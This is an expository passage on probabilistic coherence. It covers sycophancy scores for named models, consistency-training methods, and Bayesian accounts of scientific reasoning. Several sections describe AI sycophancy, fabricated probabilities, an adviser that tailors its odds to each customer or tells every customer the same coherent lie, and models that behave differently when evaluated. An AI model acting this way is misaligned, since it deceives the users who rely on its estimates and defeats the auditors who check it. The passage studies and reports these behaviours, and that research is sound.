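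The Pander Score measures how far, in log-odds, a model's expressed probability moves when the user's probability moves. A score of 20 means that the model's probability moves a fifth as far as the user's. The table gives scores for six flagship models of August 2026. It also converts each score into the gap between the probabilities the model would give to two users, one who puts a claim at 0.8 and one who puts it at 0.2. The conversion uses a claim for which the model's answers centre on 0.5.

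| Model | Score in conversation | Gap (percentage points) | Score under instruction | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 19 | 70 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 11 | 65 | 42 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 10 | 34 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 5 | 18 | 12 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 1 | 19 | 13 |

In conversation, GLM-5.2 would tell the user who believes the claim that it is about 60% likely to be true, and tell the user who doubts the claim that it is about 60% likely to be false. Claude Fable 5 would give both users almost the same answer.

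All 18 models in the study deferred more when the user assigned a task. In one example, a doctor writes that a patient's symptoms "clearly indicate no serious risk" and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model that would question this claim in conversation may write the report without objecting. Botas and colleagues counted only instructions for which an accurate answer mattered, so that harmless requests such as debate notes would not raise the score.

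The choice of judge barely affects the ranking of the models, but it does affect their scores. Under instruction, one judge's scores were 6 to 34 points higher than the other's. The table is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how far a particular answer will move.

### Descriptions that exploit people's own incoherence

An adviser can also exploit the listener's own tendency to find an event likelier when someone spells out its parts. Amos Tversky and a fellow psychologist, Derek Koehler, explained it in 1994 with support theory, which says that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

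P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. Listing the parts of A brings to mind possibilities that the short description leaves out, which raises s(A) even though the event is the same.

In one experiment, people gave a 58% probability that a death in the United States was from natural causes. Other people judged types of natural causes separately, giving 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes. These three categories cover the same deaths, but their probabilities add up to 73%.

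Support theory also predicts that the judged probabilities of two complementary descriptions add up to 1, because the two fractions have the same denominator. Someone who checked only whether the probabilities of natural and unnatural death added up to 1 would therefore miss the inconsistency.

Suppose "approval" has a support of 6 in David's mind and "rejection" has 4, so he gives rejection a probability of 0.40. The adviser then mentions that the regulator could reject the drug because of side effects, weak trial results or problems at the factory. If these reasons have supports of 3, 2 and 1, the total for rejection rises to 6, and David raises its probability to 0.50. The adviser has said nothing false and hasn't given a number. It could make Clara more optimistic by listing the ways the drug could be approved without listing the reasons for rejection.

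Listing possibilities can also be good advice, because people forget things that matter. It becomes manipulative when an adviser lists them only for the outcome they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes exaggerating one option's advantages and understating the other's as a typical manipulative tactic. Selective detail can do this without a false statement. A listener can reduce the effect by asking for both outcomes in equal detail.

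Experiments support the effect on human judgment, but the claim that an AI adviser could use it to sell shares is an inference from those experiments.

### Do AI systems choose probabilities for their effect?

If a model agrees with users to win their approval, it should agree less when they can't see its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They gave the models multiple-choice questions along with a user's belief in a wrong answer, and said either that the user would see the reply and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's belief moved the answers by a similar amount in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see their answers.

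The models also followed wrong claims from apparently credible sources, such as experts, far more often than wrong claims from the user. However, an unsupported claim moved the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is mostly a failure to weigh evidence properly. By the definition above, it is closer to error than to manipulation.

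Their result suggests that the models don't work out in each conversation which answer will please the user. But training may still have made agreement a habit that persists when there is no user to please. As Bengio and colleagues note, training on human ratings rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them. That effect can then shape a model's answers even if the model doesn't plan to please anyone. A company that knew this and kept the training because agreeable answers retain customers would arguably be manipulating those customers itself.

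*CogManip* (2026) looks for more deliberate behaviour by comparing a model's reasoning with what it tells the user over several turns. One of the benchmark's 15 manipulation strategies is fabrication, in which the model gives specific false data to support its position, although its reasoning contains no solid evidence or explicit source. A probability invented to persuade Clara would count as fabrication. But a model may also invent a figure because it needs one for its reply and has none, and its written reasoning may not show why it did so.

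None of the experiments by Bisbee, Atwell, Botas, Shapira and their colleagues offered a model a reward that depended on what the user did next. They show that probabilities and judgments can shift with the listener or the source, but they don't show a deployed model choosing a probability for its effect on the user. The example of the broker's adviser is therefore an argument about what incentives could produce. A direct test would give the adviser the same evidence twice, with a commission on a different purchase each time, and check whether its probabilities shifted to favor the purchase that earned the commission.

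### Comparing answers between people

Clara and David could discover the conflict by talking to each other. An auditor could do the same on a larger scale by posing as different customers.

The conflict has two possible causes, so the auditor needs to ask about both outcomes as each customer. If the adviser gives approval 0.8 and rejection 0.6 whoever asks, the wording of the question causes the conflict. If it gives Clara 0.8 for approval and 0.2 for rejection, but gives David 0.4 and 0.6, it is adapting its answers to the customer. Only a comparison between customers reveals this second problem. Each customer's probabilities already add up to 1, so a filter that makes them add up within each conversation would not help.

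Random variation complicates the comparison. If each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, as Yamin and colleagues found for medical estimates, the sum of two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A total of 1.1 could easily be due to chance, but 1.4 probably isn't. Repeating the questions shows whether the errors consistently favour what each customer believes or what the broker wants to sell.

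Different answers can be legitimate when the facts differ, as when two patients ask about their own chances of recovery. Clara and David are asking about the same drug, so different answers are justified only if one of them supplied relevant information that the other didn't. An adviser could also treat the auditor differently from real customers. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

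A developer could pass the audit by making the adviser ignore what customers say, but this would also make it worse at learning from them. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, half the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, and the added claim gave the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source offered a justified correction, Opus accepted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. An audit should therefore include some customers who supply good evidence and check that the adviser responds to it.

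### A false account that fits together

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for approval, but the adviser tells every customer 0.8. It gives rejection 0.2, split into 0.10 for side effects, 0.06 for weak trial results and 0.04 for problems at the factory. These answers pass every consistency check. The adviser can answer any further question consistently by calculating from the same false probability distribution.

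Keeping to one account does limit what the adviser can gain. At the prices above, it can persuade Clara or David to buy but not both, so the broker loses a commission. The account also has to fit any facts that customers can check, such as published trial results. Bengio and colleagues argue that training a model for consistency in a suitable way would make this kind of coordinated deception rare.

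A coherent falsehood may also be more convincing than an inconsistent one, because a contradiction is one of the few signs of error that people can notice without knowing the subject. This is an argument, and the related experiments described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* (2025) did not test coherence. Researchers tested 19 AI models on political issues and found that arguments packed with information were the most convincing, but that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

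Outcomes can eventually expose an adviser that lies often. If it gives 100 drugs a 0.8 chance when the evidence supports 0.5, about 50 will be approved instead of 80. But if it is honest about 99 drugs and lies about one, the expected number of approvals falls only from 80 to 79.7, while chance alone typically moves the total by about four.

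## Can language models be made more consistent?

Researchers have made language models more consistent, but the gains so far are partial, and a method that fixes one kind of conflict can leave others unfixed. Asking all the related questions in one prompt helps a lot and averaging repeated answers helps a little, but neither is much use to someone who wants one answer to one question. The other options are to correct a model's answers after it gives them, as Chadwick and colleagues' "rationality layer" does, or to train the model further.

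### Correcting answers afterwards

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster, which compares a forecast with related forecasts before returning it. It works in three steps:

1. It writes the related questions that a consistency check needs, such as the question's negation.
2. It asks an ordinary model for each probability separately.
3. It calculates the prices to which an opponent would move these probabilities to guarantee the largest profit, and returns the new price for the original question.

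A model that gives probability a to an event and b to its negation has in effect given two estimates of the event's probability, a and 1 − b. The corrected probability is halfway between them in log-odds. The doctor's adviser gave 0.25 for having a disease and 0.68 for not having it, so the two estimates are 0.25 and 0.32, and ArbitrageForecaster would return 0.28.

The corrected answers can still conflict. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer by comparing it with the second, which gives about 0.55, and corrects the second by comparing it with the third, which gives about 0.65. The first two answers are still about 0.1 apart. Applying the correction repeatedly can help, but each extra round of the negation check doubles the number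 of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16 forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues tried up to four rounds with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the program corrected for, and more rounds led to larger gains. The gain was largest for negation and smallest for the law of total probability. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. But the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on any other check or more accurate.

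The accuracy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a whole set of probabilities, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one number from the set. If ArbitrageForecaster changes a forecast of rain from 0.6 to 0.5, the new forecast is less accurate whenever it rains.

### Training a model on its own statements

ArbitrageForecaster leaves the underlying model unchanged, so it has to repeat its work for every question. Training the model to be more consistent might make this unnecessary. In an early experiment, Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained 60 small language models from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences could express only which of two items came first in a ranking of 200. Each model's training texts were written by fifteen simulated authors, who were each consistent but disagreed with one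 another about parts of the ranking. To measure a model's credence in "a comes before b", Betz and Richardson hid the word for "comes before" and used the probability that the model gave to that word.

Although the authors were consistent, the models sometimes were not. If a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c, so a model's credence in the third statement should be at least the product of its credences in the first two. Some models' credences violated this rule in more than 15% of tests. Betz and Richardson suggest that the models combine the authors' opinions sentence by sentence, which can produce contradictions for the same reason that majority votes can produce cycles.

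Each model then wrote new texts, starting from statements to which it assigned a high probability, and trained on them for 300 steps, with some of the original text mixed in. This self-training reduced violations of the ranking rule and made the models' conditional probabilities more consistent with each other and less dependent on the order of the statements in the prompt. The credences in a statement and its negation already added up to about 1, so they had little room for improvement. By the average measure, the models got no better at becoming certain of a statement when the prompt contained premises that proved it.

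Self-training mattered most when the models had to learn something new. Betz and Richardson introduced a statement that contradicted a belief all the authors shared. Models that continued self-training accepted the statement and adjusted their other credences without becoming less coherent, though they followed Bayes' rule only roughly. Models that trained on the statement without writing new texts also accepted it, but became much less consistent.

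This is encouraging because nobody had to tell the models which statements were true. But the artificial language has no synonyms, no "and" or "or", and only one subject, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary English could remove its inconsistencies in the same way.

### Training on outcomes or on correct probabilities

A model might also become more consistent by becoming a better forecaster, since the best possible probabilities are coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus and 52,183 questions that other models had written from news articles. A typical news question is who will become a country's next prime minister, and the model answers with a name and a probability.

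Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. A correct name earned 1 point. The model also received 1 − (1 − q)² if the name was correct and −q² if it was wrong, where q is its stated probability. This second reward is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. When they used the Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near 0 about 40% of the time, which avoids losing points. Adding the point for a correct name reduced this to about 4%.

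The reward did not compare the model's answers with one another, but Chandak and colleagues tested the model's consistency before and after training, using Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028. The table shows the average arbitrage profit for each check, where a lower profit means more consistent answers.

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
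| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| And–or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Double conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

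The paper's main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, but the ten results in the table support a figure of 15%. The improvement was only 4% on Paleka and colleagues' second measure, which is based on random sampling.

After training, nine checks improved, but the most basic one, whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, got worse. The profit an opponent could make by betting against the model on this check rose from 0.043 to 0.063. That is equivalent to the model giving 0.60 to both an event and its negation before training, and about 0.62 to both afterward. This may be because about 96% of the training questions asked for a name or another short answer, so the model rarely had to say how likely something was not to happen. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since only one model was compared before and after training.

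The benefits for accuracy were clearer than those for consistency, which did not improve on every one of the ten checks. On 302 new questions about events between May and August 2025, the trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is many times larger. It also became better calibrated on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting.

Outcomes are a noisy guide to probabilities, because an event with a probability of 0.7 either happens or doesn't. In some tasks a program can calculate the correct probability, and a model can learn from that instead. In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), which Andrews describes, Qiu and colleagues found that language models applied Bayes' rule incorrectly, then trained them to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian model. Performance improved greatly, and the improvement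 carried over to new tasks. This suggests that models can learn a general skill of updating probabilities by imitating examples. But someone has to build the Bayesian model, and that is much harder for questions about elections or wars than for a well-defined exercise.

### Expecting to change one's mind

Consistency also limits how a forecaster can expect its probabilities to change. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but the average of the possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the present one. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

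E[θₙ₊ₖ given the first n pieces of evidence] = θₙ

Here θₙ is the probability after n pieces of evidence, θₙ₊ₖ is the probability after k more, and E stands for the expected value, or weighted average.

In the Leeds example, the probability of rain is 0.40. The train has a 0.32 probability of being late, which would raise the probability of rain to 0.625, and a 0.68 probability of being punctual, which would lower it to 0.294. The expected future probability is 0.32 × 0.625 + 0.68 × 0.294 = 0.40, which matches the present probability, as it should. This is the law of total probability again, applied to evidence that hasn't arrived yet. A forecaster who planned to move to 0.7 if the train was late and stay at 0.4 if it was punctual would have an expected future probability of about 0.50, so by their own reasoning their present 0.40 would be too low.

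Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested a version of this property in which the new evidence is the model's own earlier answers. They told a model to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one chat, and read its token probabilities for each new answer. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. If its probability for A rises to 0.7 after it answers A and falls to 0.45 after it answers B, its expected probability for A is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, so there is no drift. If the probability falls to 0.3 after it answers B instead, the expected probability is 0.54, and the model drifts towards B.

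Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to sample a few answers as usual and put them in the prompt as a starting point. The second was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched those it would give a few answers later, which did not require knowing the correct answers.

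The researchers trained the models on one set of common-sense questions and tested them on new questions from that set and from two others. Training substantially reduced the drift on all three sets, both for Llama and for OLMo 3 7B, another open model. Combining the two remedies worked best. Llama's accuracy hardly changed. With both remedies and five starting answers, it was 62.2%, 80.5% and 77.0% on the three sets, compared with 61.2%, 80.5% and 78.0% when the researchers asked each question directly.

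The effect on calibration was mixed. With five starting answers, the trained model was better calibrated than direct questioning on all three sets, but with one, it was worse on a set of science questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift makes a model more consistent but doesn't guarantee good calibration. For example, a model that gave a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and never changed that estimate would have no drift.

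The gain carried over to new questions, but the test measures only whether the model's repeated answers to the same question in the same chat are consistent. The test doesn't show whether the model's probabilities for rain and dry weather would add up to 1 if it were asked for them in separate chats.

### Rewarding agreement directly

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures of language models have a common cause, which is that training scores each answer separately. They propose scoring groups of related answers as well, for example with 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they don't. A developer could use such a score in three ways:

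1. Consider only versions of the model whose answers are consistent, and choose the one that does best on the ordinary training score.
2. Subtract a penalty for inconsistency from the ordinary score, with a weight that sets how much it matters.
3. Find the consistent answers closest to the model's current ones, and train the model towards them.

Paleka and colleagues suggest something close to the third approach, which is to train a model on the corrected forecasts that ArbitrageForecaster produces.

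The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't require correct answers. Pres and colleagues also point out that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing a good answer, so language models could do much of the judging. The same method could target sycophancy by penalising a model when its answer changes with the user's opinion.

Pres and colleagues hope that training models on some kinds of consistency will make them more consistent in general, much as instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions they haven't seen before. The evidence so far is discouraging but indirect. ArbitrageForecaster's gains did not carry over to other checks, but it only adjusts a model's outputs, so the model itself could not learn to be more consistent. Chandak and colleagues did train their model, which then did worse on the negation check and better on other checks, but their training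 did not reward consistency.

Andrews proposes using arbitrage profit as the penalty. A developer would generate events whose logical relations are known, ask the model for their probabilities, calculate the largest sure profit a bettor could make from them, and train the model to reduce it. The penalty shrinks smoothly as the answers improve and, unlike a list of separate checks, reaches zero only when the whole set of probabilities is coherent.

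The opponent's bets show how the penalty would change a model. In the earlier stock example, the opponent bet on only three of the 14 answers. The penalty would raise the probability of a small fall and the probability of a small rise, and lower the probability that either happens. It would not change the other 11 answers until another conflict became the most profitable for the opponent.

Andrews suggests including several wordings of each question, so that the penalty also covers differences between the answers to them. He also suggests using a second model to look for questions that expose conflicts. Andrews and Sarkar think training could encourage a model to work through related events before answering a single question, because GPT-OSS-120B was almost coherent when given all the events together. Neither paper trains a model in any of these ways.

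### Why coherence can't be the only goal

Any coherent set of probabilities has an arbitrage profit of zero, however wrong it is. Suppose a developer trains a model only to avoid the penalty, and the model learns to give the same forecast for Leeds every day, whatever the weather charts show. It assigns 0.97 to dry weather with a punctual train and 0.01 to each of the other three combinations. It answers every question by adding the relevant numbers, so it assigns 0.02 to rain, 0.02 to a late train and 0.03 to at least one of the two.

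The table compares this dogmatic forecast with two others. It gives each forecast's expected Brier score, averaged over the three questions, if the original probabilities for Leeds are correct.

| Forecast | Rain | Late train | At least one | Arbitrage profit | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.236 |
| Incoherent | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.027 | 0.262 |
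| Dogmatic | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.394 |

The penalty is the same for the dogmatic forecast as for the right one, and higher for the incoherent forecast, which gets two answers out of three exactly right. Asking more questions doesn't help. Paleka and colleagues expect that many different checks would be difficult to pass without a consistent picture of the world, but the dogmatic model's picture is consistent and still false.

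The penalty therefore has to be combined with a score for accuracy, as Andrews and Pres et al. both recognise. One could train the model to minimise the Brier score plus the arbitrage profit multiplied by some weight. With a weight of 1, the totals are 0.236 for the right forecast, 0.289 for the incoherent one and 0.394 for the dogmatic one. The right forecast has the lowest total at any weight, because it has the best expected Brier score and no incoherence. But the weight still matters for a model that can't find the right forecast. Above a weight of about 5, the dogmatic forecast has a lower total than the incoherent one, so training could push a fairly good forecaster towards dogmatism.

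Brier scores require known outcomes, so using them loses part of the advantage of a penalty that needs no correct answers. A developer could use the Brier score for questions whose answers are known and the penalty for the rest. This might fail if the model can tell the two kinds apart, because it could learn to answer accurately about last year's events but with unwarranted certainty about events in 2040. Another option, which Pres and colleagues suggest, is to limit how far training moves the model from its original answers. That would prevent the extreme forecast above, but it would also preserve some of the model's original mistakes.

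Training a model to be consistent can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a neutral user and a wrong one to a user who holds a mistaken view. Training could make the two answers consistent by changing either one. Pres and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) as evidence that consistency training can increase sycophancy, at least in models that researchers set up to study such flaws.

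## What does scientific reasoning require of probabilities?

A scientist's probabilities have to be consistent with each other and respond to evidence. Bayesian philosophers of science try to explain how probabilities can do both. On their account, scientists have credences in theories as well as in observations, and the rules of probability connect these credences.

Suppose exactly one of two theories is true, and a scientist gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. A certain result in the next experiment has a probability of 0.2 if the first theory is true and 0.7 if the second is. By the law of total probability, the scientist should expect the result with a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40. If it occurs, Bayes' rule lowers the first theory's probability to 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3 and raises the second's to 0.7. If it doesn't occur, the first theory's probability rises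 to 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8.

The scientist can't change one of these numbers and keep all the others. If she decides that the result has a probability of 0.5, she could lower the first theory's prior to 0.4, and its probability after the result would then be 0.16. Or she could raise the probability that the second theory gives the result from 0.7 to 0.95, and the first theory's probability after the result would then be 0.24. If the two predictions stay at 0.2 and 0.7, no choice of priors can put the result's probability outside that range, because it is an average of the predictions weighted by the priors.

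The same arithmetic explains why a surprising prediction strongly supports a theory when it comes true. In 1919, astronomers observed the Sun bending starlight, as Einstein's general theory of relativity entailed. When scientists make an observation that a theory entails, the theory's new probability is its prior probability divided by the prior probability of the observation. A theory with a prior of 0.1 rises to 0.125 if scientists had given the observation a probability of 0.8, and to 0.5 if they had given it 0.2.

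However, coherence alone doesn't guarantee that someone will learn from experience. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible sequence of black and non-black ravens as equally likely, then sees 100 ravens, all black. They will still give the next raven a 0.5 chance of being black, even though their probabilities are coherent and they have followed Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long dispute over what else to require. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require priors to avoid bias, for example by spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Objective Bayesians must apply this requirement carefully, because spreading credence evenly over sequences prevents learning in the raven example.

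### Planning how to update

The theorem about bets in de Finetti's set-up applies only to probabilities held at a single time, so it can't show that the scientist should move to 0.3 when the result comes in. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book with bets placed at different times to fill this gap, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

Suppose the scientist plans to lower the first theory to 0.2 after the result, instead of 0.3. Before the experiment, an opponent sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

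1. For 12p, a ticket that pays £1 if the result occurs and the first theory is true.
2. For 18p, a ticket that pays 30p if the result doesn't occur.
3. For 4p, a ticket that pays 10p if the result occurs.

She has paid 34p. If the result doesn't occur, the second ticket pays 30p and the others pay nothing. If it does occur, the third ticket pays 10p, and the first becomes a simple bet on the theory, which the opponent buys back for 20p, now her fair price. Either way she gets 30p and loses 4p, whether or not the theory is true. In general, the loss per £1 is the gap between her conditional probability and the probability she plans to adopt, multiplied by the probability of the evidence: (0.3 − 0.2) × 0.40 = 0.04. If she planned to move to 0.4 instead, the opponent would reverse every trade.

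This argument can also be made without bets. By her own present probabilities, moving her credence in the first theory to 0.3 after the result gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while moving it to 0.2 gives 0.22.

The main objection, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is that the opponent has to know the scientist's plan before the experiment to tell whether to sell the tickets or buy them. Someone who has no plan and just ends up at 0.2 isn't open to a sure loss. The argument therefore shows that anyone who plans how to update should plan to use Bayes' rule, but not that people must have a plan or keep to it. The argument still applies to a good deal of science, since researchers often fix their analysis before they collect data.

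Gallow's further objection concerns the evidence a person might receive. Suppose three theories are equally likely, and an experiment will rule out either the first or the third. Whichever it rules out, someone who updates on that fact alone will raise the probability of the second from 1/3 to 1/2. Because this rise is predictable, an opponent can buy a £1 ticket on the second theory from them for 33p now and sell it back for 50p later. The person who follows the rule is then certain to lose 17p. The remedy is to update on everything learned, including how the experiment determines which theory to rule out. If it is equally likely to rule out the first or the third when the second is true, the probability of the second stays at 1/3.

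Arguments of this kind may also support conclusions we should reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a similar set of bets supports a principle called Reflection, under which people should defer to their own future credences. But someone who has taken a drug that will make them believe in an hour that they can fly would be foolish to defer to that belief now.

Evidence is often uncertain too. If the scientist suspects a faulty instrument and is only 90% sure that the result occurred, she can take the first theory's updated probabilities with and without the result and average them, weighted by the probability of each case: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this generalisation of ordinary updating, which is the same as ordinary updating when the evidence is certain.

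### Theories that contradict themselves or each other

Some successful science doesn't seem to fit this picture. In 1913, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus only in certain orbits. He used classical physics to calculate them. But according to classical physics, a circling electron gives off energy and spirals inwards, so he assumed that it does not do so in these orbits. The model predicted the wavelengths of hydrogen's light very accurately. Philosophers disagree about whether the model was strictly contradictory or whether Bohr used only the parts of classical physics he needed.

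If Bohr's model was contradictory, a coherent physicist who noticed this had to give it a probability of 0. No evidence could then raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Yet it was reasonable to expect more correct predictions from the model. A Bayesian can say that the physicist was confident in something narrower, such as the claim that Bohr's formula gives the right wavelengths for hydrogen. That claim is consistent and can have a probability of 0.9 even if the model as a whole has a probability of 0. This repair is coherent, but the physicist still has the difficult task of judging which of the model's consequences to trust.

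Conflict between two theories is easier to handle. General relativity and quantum mechanics, in their usual forms, are incompatible, so someone who accepted both as exactly true would have contradictory beliefs. Someone can avoid this by giving each of two rival theories a probability, provided that the probabilities add up to no more than 1. They can then average the theories' predictions, using the probabilities as weights. The 0.40 in the first example is such an average, and it matches neither theory's prediction. The weights change with new evidence. After the result occurs once, they become 0.3 and 0.7, so the probability that an independent repeat will give the same result is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55.

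Averaging the predictions of different theories is useful when a scientist doesn't know which theory is right. It is less useful for relativity and quantum mechanics, because physicists mostly apply them to different things and don't average them to calculate, for example, a planet's orbit.

It also depends on the list of theories, which is rarely complete. Suppose the two theories have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 after the experiment, and someone then thinks of a third. Bayes' rule doesn't apply, because there is no new observation. One proposal is to lower the probabilities of the old theories while keeping their ratio at 3 to 7. If the new theory gets 0.2, the others fall to 0.24 and 0.56. On this view, all three numbers rest on the assumption that one of the listed theories is true. The philosopher John Earman objects that people need probabilities without such an assumption when they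 make decisions.

### Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

The axioms give probability 1 to anything true in every possible case, including every logical truth. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim is never more likely than what follows from it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

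Mathematicians' probabilities aren't fully coherent, and this doesn't seem to harm their work. In 2016, for example, they had good but inconclusive evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They couldn't reasonably have been certain on that evidence, but a fully coherent reasoner would have been certain either that the hypothesis was true or that it was false.

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that a person's probabilities need to respect a logical connection only once the person knows of it. This fits the betting argument quite well. An opponent has to know a digit of π to exploit someone's uncertainty about it, so the loss shows that the opponent is better informed. In the rain example, by contrast, the opponent used only the forecaster's own numbers.

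In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber tries to make room for such uncertainty without giving up coherence. He prefers to treat Bayesianism as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, rather than as a plan for a scientific robot that can express every possible claim. The scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem, such as a hypothesis h, some evidence e, and "h entails e". Garber treats the third as a single unit with no internal structure, so coherence alone allows it any probability. To give it its meaning, he adds the rule that e has probability 1 given both h and "h entails e". He proves that coherent probabilities can obey this rule while giving nearly all such sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

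Neither proposal covers what probability a mathematician should give a claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process keeps publishing theorems, and traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader exploits it using a strategy that a computer can work out in a reasonable time.

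De Finetti's standard forbids even one sure loss, while this one allows some losses as long as the reasoner doesn't keep losing to the same efficient strategy forever. Suppose that no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, and that for each digit the reasoner pays 15 cents for a share worth $1 if the digit is a 7. A trader who keeps selling these shares will collect 15 cents for each and pay out about 10 cents on average. The reasoner can prevent this only if its price approaches 10 cents, which matches the frequency of 7s, long before anyone calculates the digits.

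Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) sketch another such proof in a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. If the price of a claim kept swinging forever, a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle, and the settled prices are coherent. A claim's price settles at exactly 1 only if the claim is provable, and at exactly 0 only if it is refutable.

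The team also gives an algorithm that meets the standard, so the standard is achievable. But they call their account "ultimately impractical", because the algorithm wastes computing power and most of its guarantees concern the very long run. A mathematician can't use it to determine whether 60% is the right credence in a conjecture today. The account does give a precise sense in which a reasoner can be incoherent now and still be reasoning well, by removing its incoherences faster than a clever opponent can profit from them.

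### Evidence that everyone already knows

Uncertainty about logic also matters for ordinary science. By 1915, astronomers had known for over half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein then found that general relativity gave the right figure, and this increased his confidence in the theory. But he was already certain of the observation, so its probability was 1, both overall and given the theory. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the theory's probability by 1 / 1, which leaves it unchanged. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this as an objection to Bayesianism in 1980 and pointed out that Copernicus and Newton also argued from old observations.

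Garber answers that Einstein learned a different fact, that his theory entails the shift. Suppose that before doing the calculation, Einstein gave his theory a probability of 0.2 and was sure that it would yield some definite figure for Mercury. The theory could then be true only if it yielded the figure that astronomers had observed. If he thought the probability of its yielding that figure was 0.5, finding that it did would raise the theory's probability to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

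This account captures what seems to have happened, but it has several weaknesses. The increase depends on assumptions about Einstein's earlier credences, and critics have questioned whether a reasonable scientist must share them. Van Fraassen argues that allowing ignorance of some logical facts while demanding coherence elsewhere leads to contradiction. Earman gives the example of a physics student who hears that general relativity explains Mercury's orbit before she hears anything else about the theory. She never has a credence in the theory without knowing this, yet Mercury's orbit supports the theory for her too.

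Garber separates Einstein's actual change of mind from the question of why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence today. To answer that question, he suggests asking how much the observation would raise the probability of general relativity if we hadn't already known about it. This would help the student, but it requires specifying what her other credences would have been without that knowledge.

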